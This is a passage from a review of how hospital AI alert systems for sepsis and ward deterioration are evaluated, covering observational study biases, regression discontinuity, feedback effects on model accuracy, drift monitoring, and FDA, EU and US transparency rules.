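Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and the patient's organ failure score had risen by at least two points. This excludes patients who received a single dose on suspicion. They also adjusted for how ill patients were, and found the same median organ failure score (2) and lactate (2.4) in both periods. These checks make a large influx of mild cases unlikely, but adding a tenth more patients with mild sepsis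 would hardly change a median. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the departments would be a stronger check, because changing which patients are labelled as having sepsis cannot change that total. The team did not evaluate the alert's effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

The changes in treatment also look small next to the estimated 22 lives saved. Patients received antibiotics on time in 84.6% of cases, compared with a projected 82.8%. Even if that difference applies to all 1,152 patients, only about 21 more were treated on time. The share who received every recommended step rose by five percentage points, or about 58 patients. Some patients may have received antibiotics sooner within the three-hour limit, which these figures wouldn't show, but better treatment probably doesn't account for the whole fall in deaths.

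Deaths fell clearly at one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital that serves many disadvantaged patients, but did not change significantly at the other, which takes the most complex cases. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest that some patients at the second hospital may have been too ill with other conditions for earlier treatment to help. They add that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew researchers were watching. Both departments switched on the alerts at the same time, so the study cannot compare them with a hospital that had no alerts during those months. Anything else that changed at the safety net hospital that winter would look like an effect of COMPOSER, although the team reports no other improvement projects at the time.

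*Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a before-and-after result can depend on the choice of comparison and test. This Korean study evaluated VitalCare, the commercial system that includes VC-MAES, the ward model from the threshold comparison above. Emergency calls for resuscitation averaged 10.6 per 1,000 patients from 2019 to 2022 and fell to 7.9 in 2023, but the 2023 figure includes about two months before the hospital introduced VitalCare in March. The study also compared one winter before the launch with one after it, which removes the effect of season. Between those winters, unplanned transfers to intensive care fell from 69 to 61 per 1,000 admissions (p = 0.03) and deaths from 19.7 to 16.8 (p = 0.12). These p-values match one-tailed tests. Two-tailed tests on the same counts give about 0.06 and 0.25, so neither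 change would be statistically significant.

### Staggered rollout: Kaiser Permanente

A staggered rollout resembles a stepped-wedge trial, except that managers choose the order in which hospitals switch on the system. Researchers can still compare hospitals with and without alerts in the same month. But if the best-organised hospitals go first, researchers may mistake their other strengths for benefits of the system.

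*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluated a programme at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Every hour, a logistic regression model estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing unplanned intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reached 8%, the model sent an alert. A nurse working remotely then read the patient's record and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and called the physician. Rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. The programme hid the risk estimates from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue.

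Patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 hospital stays, 15,487 of them at hospitals already in the programme. For the other stays, the researchers calculated the alerts afterwards. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme had died, compared with 20.4% of those outside it (adjusted risk ratio 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90).

The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and transfers started the programme first, in random order. Practical and geographic considerations determined the order of the other 16. Death rates fell at every hospital, but the pattern suggests that the programme was not the only cause. The table combines the rounded figures that Escobar gives for each hospital.

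| Deaths within 30 days of an alert | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| First seven hospitals (August 2016 to December 2017) | 21% | 16% |
| Last six hospitals (November 2018 to January 2019) | 20% | 11% |

Deaths fell more at the last six hospitals to join the programme, although it is unlikely to have worked best in its first few weeks. Deaths were probably declining across Kaiser anyway, and the patients who had alerts at these hospitals all came from the final months of the study. The analysis also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may have contributed. If the researchers stopped following patients when the study period ended, they would have missed some deaths, and only among patients in the programme, because every hospital had joined by the last month.

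Escobar's analysis used a flexible curve to adjust for changes over time. Together, all the adjustments moved the ratio from a raw 0.77 to 0.84, removing almost a third of the apparent benefit. The remaining benefit depends on whether the curve captured the trend correctly.

The death rate among patients who never triggered an alert hardly changed (adjusted ratio 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02). This is some evidence against a general improvement in care, which should have lowered their death rate too. However, Escobar's team found no consistent change in measurements or treatments that could explain the lower mortality among patients with alerts, so they cannot rule out a wider change in hospital culture as the cause. Taj and colleagues judged both this study and the COMPOSER study to be at moderate risk of bias.

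Even if the whole effect is real, it cannot be attributed to the model alone, because Kaiser combined the model with remote nurses, a dedicated response nurse at each hospital, and a standard procedure that included palliative care. A hospital that installed a similar model without these staff could not expect the same result.

### DeepCARS in hospitals without a rapid response team

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepCARS, the deep learning model in the VITAL-MD trial, at three smaller Korean hospitals with no rapid response team. The study covered 164,761 admissions between January 2022 and June 2025. After DeepCARS was launched, nurses and doctors saw an alert beside the vital signs when the score reached 90. The hospitals trained staff to interpret the score but added no personnel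 and required no particular response.

| | Before DeepCARS | With DeepCARS | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 70,933 | 93,828 | |
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 102 | 108 | 0.79 (0.65 to 0.96) |
| Deaths in hospital | 897 | 983 | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.90) |
| Ward arrests with a poor neurological outcome | 63 | 85 | |

The hospitals switched to DeepCARS at different times, but the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year because the overlap between hospitals was too short. The study is therefore closer to three before-and-after comparisons than to the Kaiser study. Any general improvement in care between 2022 and 2025 would count as a benefit of DeepCARS. A national disruption to Korean health care in 2024 covered almost all of the alert period at one hospital, which supplied 44% of the admissions with DeepCARS. The disruption may have changed which patients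 went there and how staff treated them.

In a second analysis, Kim and colleagues matched patients with and without DeepCARS from the same hospital and year. Deaths were still lower with DeepCARS (ratio 0.71, 0.57 to 0.89), but the estimate for cardiac arrests became too uncertain to show a benefit (0.73, 0.40 to 1.32). This matching removes differences between years, but it still compares earlier patients with later ones at a single hospital. It therefore loses the main advantage of a staggered rollout, which is that hospitals with and without the system can be compared in the same month.

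The outcomes are also puzzling for a system designed to predict cardiac arrest. Dividing the counts by the adjusted ratios gives about 170 fewer deaths than expected but only about 29 fewer arrests. Alerts could prevent deaths that don't begin with an arrest on the ward, for example by prompting earlier antibiotics, but treatment did not start significantly sooner after an alert. A general improvement in care would produce the same pattern.

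Arrests that ended in death or serious brain damage did not become rarer. There were 0.89 per 1,000 admissions before DeepCARS and 0.91 with it, so the entire unadjusted fall was in arrests from which patients recovered well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the alerts prevented the most treatable arrests but not the most severe. That is possible, but then preventing arrests would have done little to reduce deaths, and the fall in mortality would need another explanation.

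### The New Jersey study

The largest recent study of the Epic Deterioration Index comes from 11 New Jersey hospitals owned by RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which announced the results when they appeared in *NEJM AI* in July. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced alerts. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

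An effect on deaths is more believable here than in the Kaiser study, because the increase in calls shows that staff acted differently. But the alerts were only one of several changes, as the hospitals also trained staff, added warnings to the record and sent notifications directly to the rapid response teams. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author and the health system's chief medical information officer, credited the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

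The odds of death fell by 24% before risk adjustment and by 18% after it. Some of the 24% fall therefore came from differences between the patients, and the adjustment may not have accounted for all of these differences. The health system piloted the alerts at its main hospital and then quickly extended them to the other ten, which left little time to compare hospitals with and without alerts.

The health system was also changing its record software. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the pilot began in February 2023, as the installation of Epic's records approached its final stages, with completion due in October 2024. If nurses began to record vital signs more often, more patients at fairly low risk could reach the score of 60 that triggered a red alert, which would lower the death rate among patients who reached it.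 VITAL-MD may have the same problem.

### Comparing alerts that staff did and did not act on

Another approach compares only patients who triggered an alert, grouped by how staff responded. Taj and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system that Bayesian Health sells. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a doctor or other provider within three hours had an adjusted risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

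The comparison is within the same hospitals and months, so trends over time are less of a problem. But staff decide which alerts to confirm, and their decisions depend on the patient and how busy they are. In the invented example below, responding to an alert has no effect, but patients are sicker at night, when staff answer fewer alerts.

| | Answered | Died | Not answered | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
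| Day, 100 alerts | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Night, 100 alerts | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 100 | 18 |

The death rate is 10% by day and 20% by night, whether or not anyone answers the alert. Yet overall, patients with answered alerts appear a third less likely to die. Researchers can correct for the time of day if they record it, but they can't easily correct for a nurse's impression that a patient looks unwell, or for an unusual illness that makes both diagnosis and treatment harder. If staff answer alerts for the sickest patients first, the bias can also make answering look less helpful than it is. Taj and colleagues rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias, mainly because of such differences between patients.

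A second bias arises because patients must survive long enough for staff to respond. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, and four have a cardiac arrest before anyone can reach them. Staff then respond to 48 of the remaining 96, and two patients in each half have an arrest later. The response again does nothing, but the results look like this:

- With a response, 2 of 48 patients have an arrest, or 4%.
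- Without a response, 6 of 52 have an arrest, or 12%.

The four earliest arrests all fall in the unanswered group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients enter the answered group only if they have not had the event before the response. The three-hour limit in the TREWS study keeps the problem fairly small, since few patients with sepsis die that quickly.

The problem may be greater in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), which allowed 24 hours for a response. The paper describes a trial of DeepCARS at Inha University Hospital in Incheon, where 2,906 admissions triggered an alert during 2023. The "guided" group consisted of the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours. The other 1,497 formed the "usual care" group, although the rapid response team reviewed alerts in both groups.

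| | Staff acted | No action | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) | 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88) |
| Death in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) | 0.65 (0.32 to 0.98) |

With so few events, a handful of early arrests could change the result a lot. Suppose eight of the 31 arrests in the group without action happened before staff had a fair chance to act, and that staff would otherwise have acted for half of those patients. Moving these four patients to the other group makes the arrest rates 1.34% with action and 1.81% without, and raises the raw ratio from 0.51 to 0.74.

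The survival curves have a related flaw. They measure survival from the response for patients in the guided group but from the alert for everyone else, so they leave out the hours guided patients survived between the alert and the response. A fairer analysis would measure survival from the alert for all patients and count each alert as unanswered until staff respond.

The groups also differed in staffing, because the rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 07:00 to 18:00 and many patients in the usual care group were admitted outside those hours. Patients in that group were about two years older on average and had higher early warning scores at admission, though slightly lower ones at the time of the alert. The analysis adjusted for age, admission score and day of the week, but the researchers could not collect data on other illnesses. They registered the trial in November 2024,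 almost a year after it ended.

The paper reports that cardiac arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four hours. Faster responses may explain part of this difference. But prompt responses are also more likely when the ward is well staffed and the problem is easy to recognise, and both could improve survival in other ways.

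### Just above and just below the threshold at Stanford

Gallo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, a design that largely avoids these problems. Stanford's alert went out when the Epic Deterioration Index reached 65. A patient whose score peaked at 64.8 is probably very similar to one whose score peaked at 65.2, and a single pulse reading might explain the difference. Only the second patient's nurse and physician received an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the most likely reason.

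The researchers fitted one straight line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it, giving more weight to scores closer to 65. With s for the patient's highest score, and D equal to 1 if s is at least 65 and 0 otherwise, the two lines together are:

event rate = a + b × (s − 65) + τ × D + c × D × (s − 65)

The terms with b and c let risk rise with the score at a different rate on each side of the threshold. At a score of exactly 65 both terms are zero, so τ is the jump in risk there. If the lower line reaches 35% at the threshold and the upper line starts at 25%, τ is −10 percentage points.

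The study included 9,938 patients, but the main estimate uses only the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold of 65. For patients at the threshold, the alert and the huddle that followed reduced escalations (calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). That is about one fewer patient with an escalation for every ten at the threshold, but the interval extends from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The interval included zero when the analysis used patients more than nine points from the threshold.

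The design depends on patients being similar on both sides of the threshold score of 65. Gallo and colleagues found no jump at the threshold in age, other illnesses or the timing of the highest score, and no unusual cluster of scores on either side. They also ran the same analysis on patients whose staff could not see the alerts, so there should have been no effect. The estimate was 2.7 points in the opposite direction (−3.7 to 9.1), consistent with no effect.

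A weakness is that the alert can affect a patient's highest score of the stay. Suppose a patient reaches 66, clinicians respond to the alert by giving fluids, and the score stops rising when it would otherwise have reached 80. This patient is then grouped with those just above the threshold, despite having been at higher risk than the patients just below it. Such cases would make the alert look less effective than it was. The researchers found little delay between the first score above 65 and the highest score in this range, so the bias is probably small.

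The choice of outcome is a greater concern. The huddle brings a nurse and a physician together, so they may have less need to call the rapid response team even if the patient's condition is the same. In New Jersey the alert was meant to increase these calls, and researchers treated the increase as better care, whereas the Stanford study counted them as a bad outcome. Transfers to intensive care, a clearer sign of deterioration, fell by an estimated 7.5 points at Stanford, but the interval includes zero (−16.7 to 1.6). The estimated change in deaths was −0.4 points, with an interval (−6.4 to 5.6) compatible with substantial benefit or harm.

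The result applies only to patients whose scores peak near 65. Staff may already be treating a patient who scores 85, in which case an alert would add little, and a patient who scores 40 may have nothing to prevent. The study is most useful to a hospital deciding whether to move its threshold slightly. Patients at 63 or 64 closely resemble those at 65, so alerting staff to them too would probably have a similar effect per patient, as long as the extra alerts did not make staff less likely to respond.

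## How does a model in use change the data it is judged by, and who checks it?

If an alert helps staff prevent a cardiac arrest, the hospital's records will show a high risk score with no arrest after it. Anyone who later tests the model on those records will count the alert as a false alarm. Silent tests avoid this problem because nobody sees the alerts. Once staff can see them, the recorded outcomes depend partly on the model, which makes the model harder to check, recalibrate or retrain.

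### Useful alerts that look false

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients. If staff never saw the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 36 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The table shows how the model's measured accuracy changes if staff see the alerts and their treatment prevents half or nine-tenths of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

| | Alerts hidden | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents nine-tenths |
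|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Deteriorations among the other 900 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

(With only two possible scores, flagged or not flagged, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

In the last column, the alerts prevent 36 of 76 deteriorations, but the model appears to do no better than chance. Flagged patients now deteriorate as rarely as everyone else because staff treat them in time. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might switch off a system that was saving lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) also warns against this mistake.

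Retraining on these records could do more damage. The new model would estimate only a 4% risk for patients with fast breathing and falling blood pressure, and it would stop flagging them. Staff would then no longer be prompted to treat these patients early, and the number who deteriorate would return to 40 in 100. Adding treatments to the model's inputs helps only partly, because the record may not show that a nurse checked on a patient more often.

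Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated these effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They assumed that staff acted on some predictions and prevented some of the events, and they compared models at a sensitivity of 90%. After one round of retraining, specificity fell by 9% to 39%. A mortality model built after a model for acute kidney injury (AKI) was already in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because treatment prompted by one can prevent the event that the other predicts.

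The size of these losses depends on how often staff respond and how well treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both. The trials described earlier suggest smaller effects. SCREEN reported a relative reduction in deaths of about 15% after adjustment. If alerts prevented the same share of deteriorations among flagged patients, AUROC in the example would fall only from 0.73 to 0.71.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the same effect could help explain poor results such as those of the first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. The model flagged only a third of the patients with sepsis. If its true sensitivity had been 60%, its alerts would have prevented about 1,700 further cases, or two-thirds of all the sepsis it predicted, and no trial has found an effect close to that size.

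### Predictions that make themselves come true

The opposite error can occur when a prediction of a poor outcome leads staff to do less for a patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital treats patients only if a model predicts they will survive six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit.

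With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but a routine check of AUROC would make it look like a success, because the wider gap between the two groups makes the model appear more accurate.

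This error is less likely with hospital alerts, which usually prompt staff to do more. It becomes a danger when doctors use a predicted risk of death to decide who gets a scarce intensive care bed. If doctors in the past rarely offered intensive care to a particular group, a model trained on their records will predict a high risk of death for that group. Doctors who rely on that prediction may continue to withhold care, and the deaths that follow will appear to confirm it. An alert that prompts treatment can also lead to the outcome it predicted if the treatment harms some patients. For example, rapid fluids given after a sepsis alert could make a patient with heart failure worse, and the alert would then count as correct.

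Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a change in AUROC after a model is introduced indicates harm. Their proof covers a simple case with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and now treat only one group.

| Before the model | With the model, staff treat | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
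| Everyone treated | Only patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |

The first row of the table is closest to a new ward alert, and the last is the radiotherapy example. These results don't depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so even an excellent external validation can't rule out harm. Simulations in the same paper found harmful self-fulfilling predictions with ordinary treatment effects, and some raised AUROC by more than 0.1. The table is hard to apply directly to a real ward, where doctors already treat some patients and AUROC can change because the mix of patients changes.

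Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. If the model gives a group of patients a 40% risk and alerts lead to treatment that halves it, 20% will have the event and the prediction will look too high. If 40% still have the event, either staff treated these patients as before or the new treatment made no difference. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That goes a little too far, because a model that helped doctors stop an ineffective treatment would leave survival unchanged but spare patients the side effects. But the conclusion holds for an alert meant to prevent deterioration. If its original probabilities still match outcomes after a year of use, the hospital should ask whether the alerts are achieving anything.

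### Drift over time

A model can also become less accurate for reasons unrelated to its alerts. The patients a hospital treats may change, as they did when COVID-19 arrived. A laboratory may introduce a new test that gives higher values for the same blood sample. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone with a fever, a lactate order no longer shows that a doctor is worried, and a model that learned to treat the order as a warning sign will overestimate risk.

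For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models, including a neural network, from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions over the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients about equally well, but all of them began to overestimate risk, largely because acute kidney injury became less common. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest. The more flexible models therefore had a modest advantage, though the study covered only one health system and one outcome.

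COVID-19 caused a much faster change. Across 24 US hospitals, daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Even if the alerts were right, a threshold chosen to keep the workload manageable no longer did so.

AUROC often misses drift because it measures only ranking. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a simulated model whose AUROC stays near 0.83 for a year while its expected calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12. The data are invented, so the example shows that such drift can go unnoticed, but not how often it does.

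### Control charts

Hospitals can detect drift by comparing the number of events each month with the number the model predicted. The expected number is the sum of the patients' predicted risks, and its standard deviation shows how much the count should vary by chance:

expected events = Σ p

standard deviation = √(Σ p × (1 − p))

If a ward admits 1,000 patients a month with an average 5% risk of deterioration, the expected number who deteriorate is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. A control chart plots the monthly count with limits three standard deviations either side of the expected number, here 29 and 71. A count outside these limits is very unlikely to be due to chance.

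These limits are too wide to detect a gradual change. If the true number rose to 60 a month, most months would still fall inside them. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + observed − expected − allowance)

With an allowance of 3.5 events and an action limit of 28, a ward with 60 deteriorations a month would add 6.5 to its total each month and pass the limit in the fifth. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but produce more false warnings, the same trade-off as with the alerts.

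A control chart can't identify the cause of a change. In the example with 1,000 ward patients, effective alerts reduced deteriorations from 76 to 56, so the chart would show the model overestimating risk. A healthier group of patients would produce the same pattern. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring treatment and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. A hospital could chart the number of alerts, the share followed by a change in care, and the share of missing laboratory values. If alerts double in a week when lactate results stop reaching the record, a data fault is the likely cause.

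### Withholding some alerts at random

To separate drift from the effect of treatment, a hospital can hide a random share of alerts from staff. Suppose a model flags 2,000 patients a year and the software hides the alerts for 200 of them. Among the 1,800 patients whose alerts staff can see, 20% deteriorate. Without the hidden group, the hospital couldn't distinguish between these two situations:

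| | Deteriorated, alerts hidden | Deteriorated, alerts visible | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 40% | 20% | Accurate model, effective alerts |
| Situation B | 20% | 20% | Less accurate model, alerts with little effect |

With 200 hidden alerts, the 40% figure would have a 95% interval of about 33 to 47%, precise enough to tell the two situations apart. Developers can also use the hidden group for retraining, because alerts have not altered its outcomes. They can combine it with the patients who never reached the threshold, counting each patient with a hidden alert ten times to also represent the nine similar patients whose alerts were visible. But 200 patients a year are too few to train a deep network well on high-risk patients, so the group is more useful for recalibration.

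The ethical objection to hiding alerts is that the hospital deliberately doesn't tell the nurse that a patient may be in danger. In situation A, hiding 200 alerts would lead to about 40 extra deteriorations a year. Those patients would be harmed by a check that mainly benefits others, and they might never know about it.

Defenders of randomly withholding alerts can reply that the hospital usually doesn't know whether its alerts help. Trials have had mixed results, and alerts can do harm. Patients whose alerts are withheld still receive normal care, and nurses can still call for help. Without a comparison group, a hospital might run a useless or harmful system for years, which could hurt more patients than withholding alerts for a short period.

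This reply is convincing when a hospital first introduces a model, but it weakens as evidence of benefit grows. A hospital could reasonably withhold some alerts at the start, have an ethics committee review the plan, and stop withholding them once the results clearly favour visible alerts. Later checks could hide only alerts just above the threshold, where the expected benefit is smallest, but they would reveal little about the highest-risk patients. A hospital could also randomise wards or clinicians instead of patients, a design that Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to a before-and-after comparison.

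### Scheduled recalibration

Many hospitals could recalibrate a model every year using the methods described earlier. This corrects ordinary drift but can also undo the benefit of an effective alert. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without an alert and a 20% risk with one, and the alert threshold is 25%.

1. In the first year, the model predicts 40%, staff receive alerts, and 20% of the group deteriorate.
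2. The hospital recalibrates the model to those outcomes. It now predicts 20%, which is below the threshold.
3. In the second year, staff receive no alerts for this group, and 40% deteriorate.
4. The hospital recalibrates again, and the alerts return.

The model would match the latest outcomes after every update but still fail these patients every second year. Recalibrating on patients whose alerts were hidden avoids this cycle. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend considering another option, a prediction-under-intervention model. It estimates what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment, such as no extra action by staff. This is closer to what staff need to know, but developers must estimate the effect of treatment from past records, in which sicker patients often received more treatment.

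### Standards for reporting and appraisal

TRIPOD+AI is one of two main standards for prediction models, both of which apply to simple regressions as well as deep networks. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in 2024 as a checklist of 27 items that a paper should report, such as where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, and how they handled missing values. The checklist makes a study easier to judge, but a paper can report every item and still describe a poor model.

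PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge the quality of prediction model studies, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The questions cover the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For example, a reviewer using it should mark the unequal minimum stays in the Korean simulation of AKI alerts as a possible source of bias.

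Journals and reviewers apply these standards to published studies, so they don't cover a model that a hospital buys and never writes about.

### FDA policy and authorised models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device unless it falls under an exemption. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets all four of the following conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

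1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, or patterns of repeated measurements from a monitoring system.
2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations instead of a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

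Most hospital alerts fail at least one of these conditions. The current guidance dates from January 29, 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives examples similar to the systems in earlier sections. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's information and alerts staff is a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for deterioration meets none of the four conditions.

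The fourth condition matters most for these models. The FDA thinks staff facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation and are more likely to accept it uncritically. Listing the factors behind a score therefore doesn't exempt a sepsis alert from regulation as a device. The 2026 guidance relaxed the third condition for software that makes a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but not for urgent predictions. A tool that estimates someone's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device.

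The FDA has authorised several models of this kind:

- Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the company Prenosis, received authorisation in April 2024 as a new type of device. It estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, but only for patients for whom a doctor has already ordered a blood culture.
- eCART, the gradient-boosted deterioration score, received clearance in 2024.
- CLEWICU, which predicts unstable circulation in intensive care, received clearance in 2021.

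Clearance means the FDA found a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance normally doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better. South Korea's regulator approved DeepCARS in 2021, several years before the VITAL-MD trial began.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA authorisation, although the agency's guidance describes software of that kind as a device. The guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets a binding law.

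The FDA also lets a manufacturer describe planned updates in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan", so that it doesn't need a new authorisation for each one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the agency's principles for monitoring after authorisation focus mainly on predictive accuracy. A manufacturer could follow its change control plan and still retrain a successful model until it stopped flagging the kind of patients it had helped.

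### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 treats software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and therefore most hospital risk models. Manufacturers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Hospitals must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it.

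If a system continues to learn after release, the Act also requires its manufacturer to reduce the risk of feedback, in which biased outputs affect the data the system later learns from. This wording applies to a network that updates itself, but a hospital that retrains a fixed model once a year can create the same feedback.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies its duties for high-risk systems to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers and hospitals should confirm which date is in force.

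### US transparency rules

Since January 2025, federally certified health record software in the US has had to give users 31 facts, known as source attributes, about any predictive tool it supplies. These include the tool's developer and funder, intended use, training data, test results, and monitoring plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must be able to read them in plain language. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

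Both requirements are about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical essay on the change, reports ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules.

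Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. This is a strong objection, because a hospital choosing a sepsis model needs to know whether the developer tested it on patients like its own, even if a nurse has no time to read about training data during a shift. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, since hospitals already use models that the FDA has never authorised.

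After December 28, hospitals will have to obtain this information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they require all 31 attributes at purchase and with every update, and keep a local record of which alerts staff override. A large health system can probably insist on such terms and employ people to analyse the results, but a small hospital that depends on one record supplier may have neither the bargaining power nor the staff.
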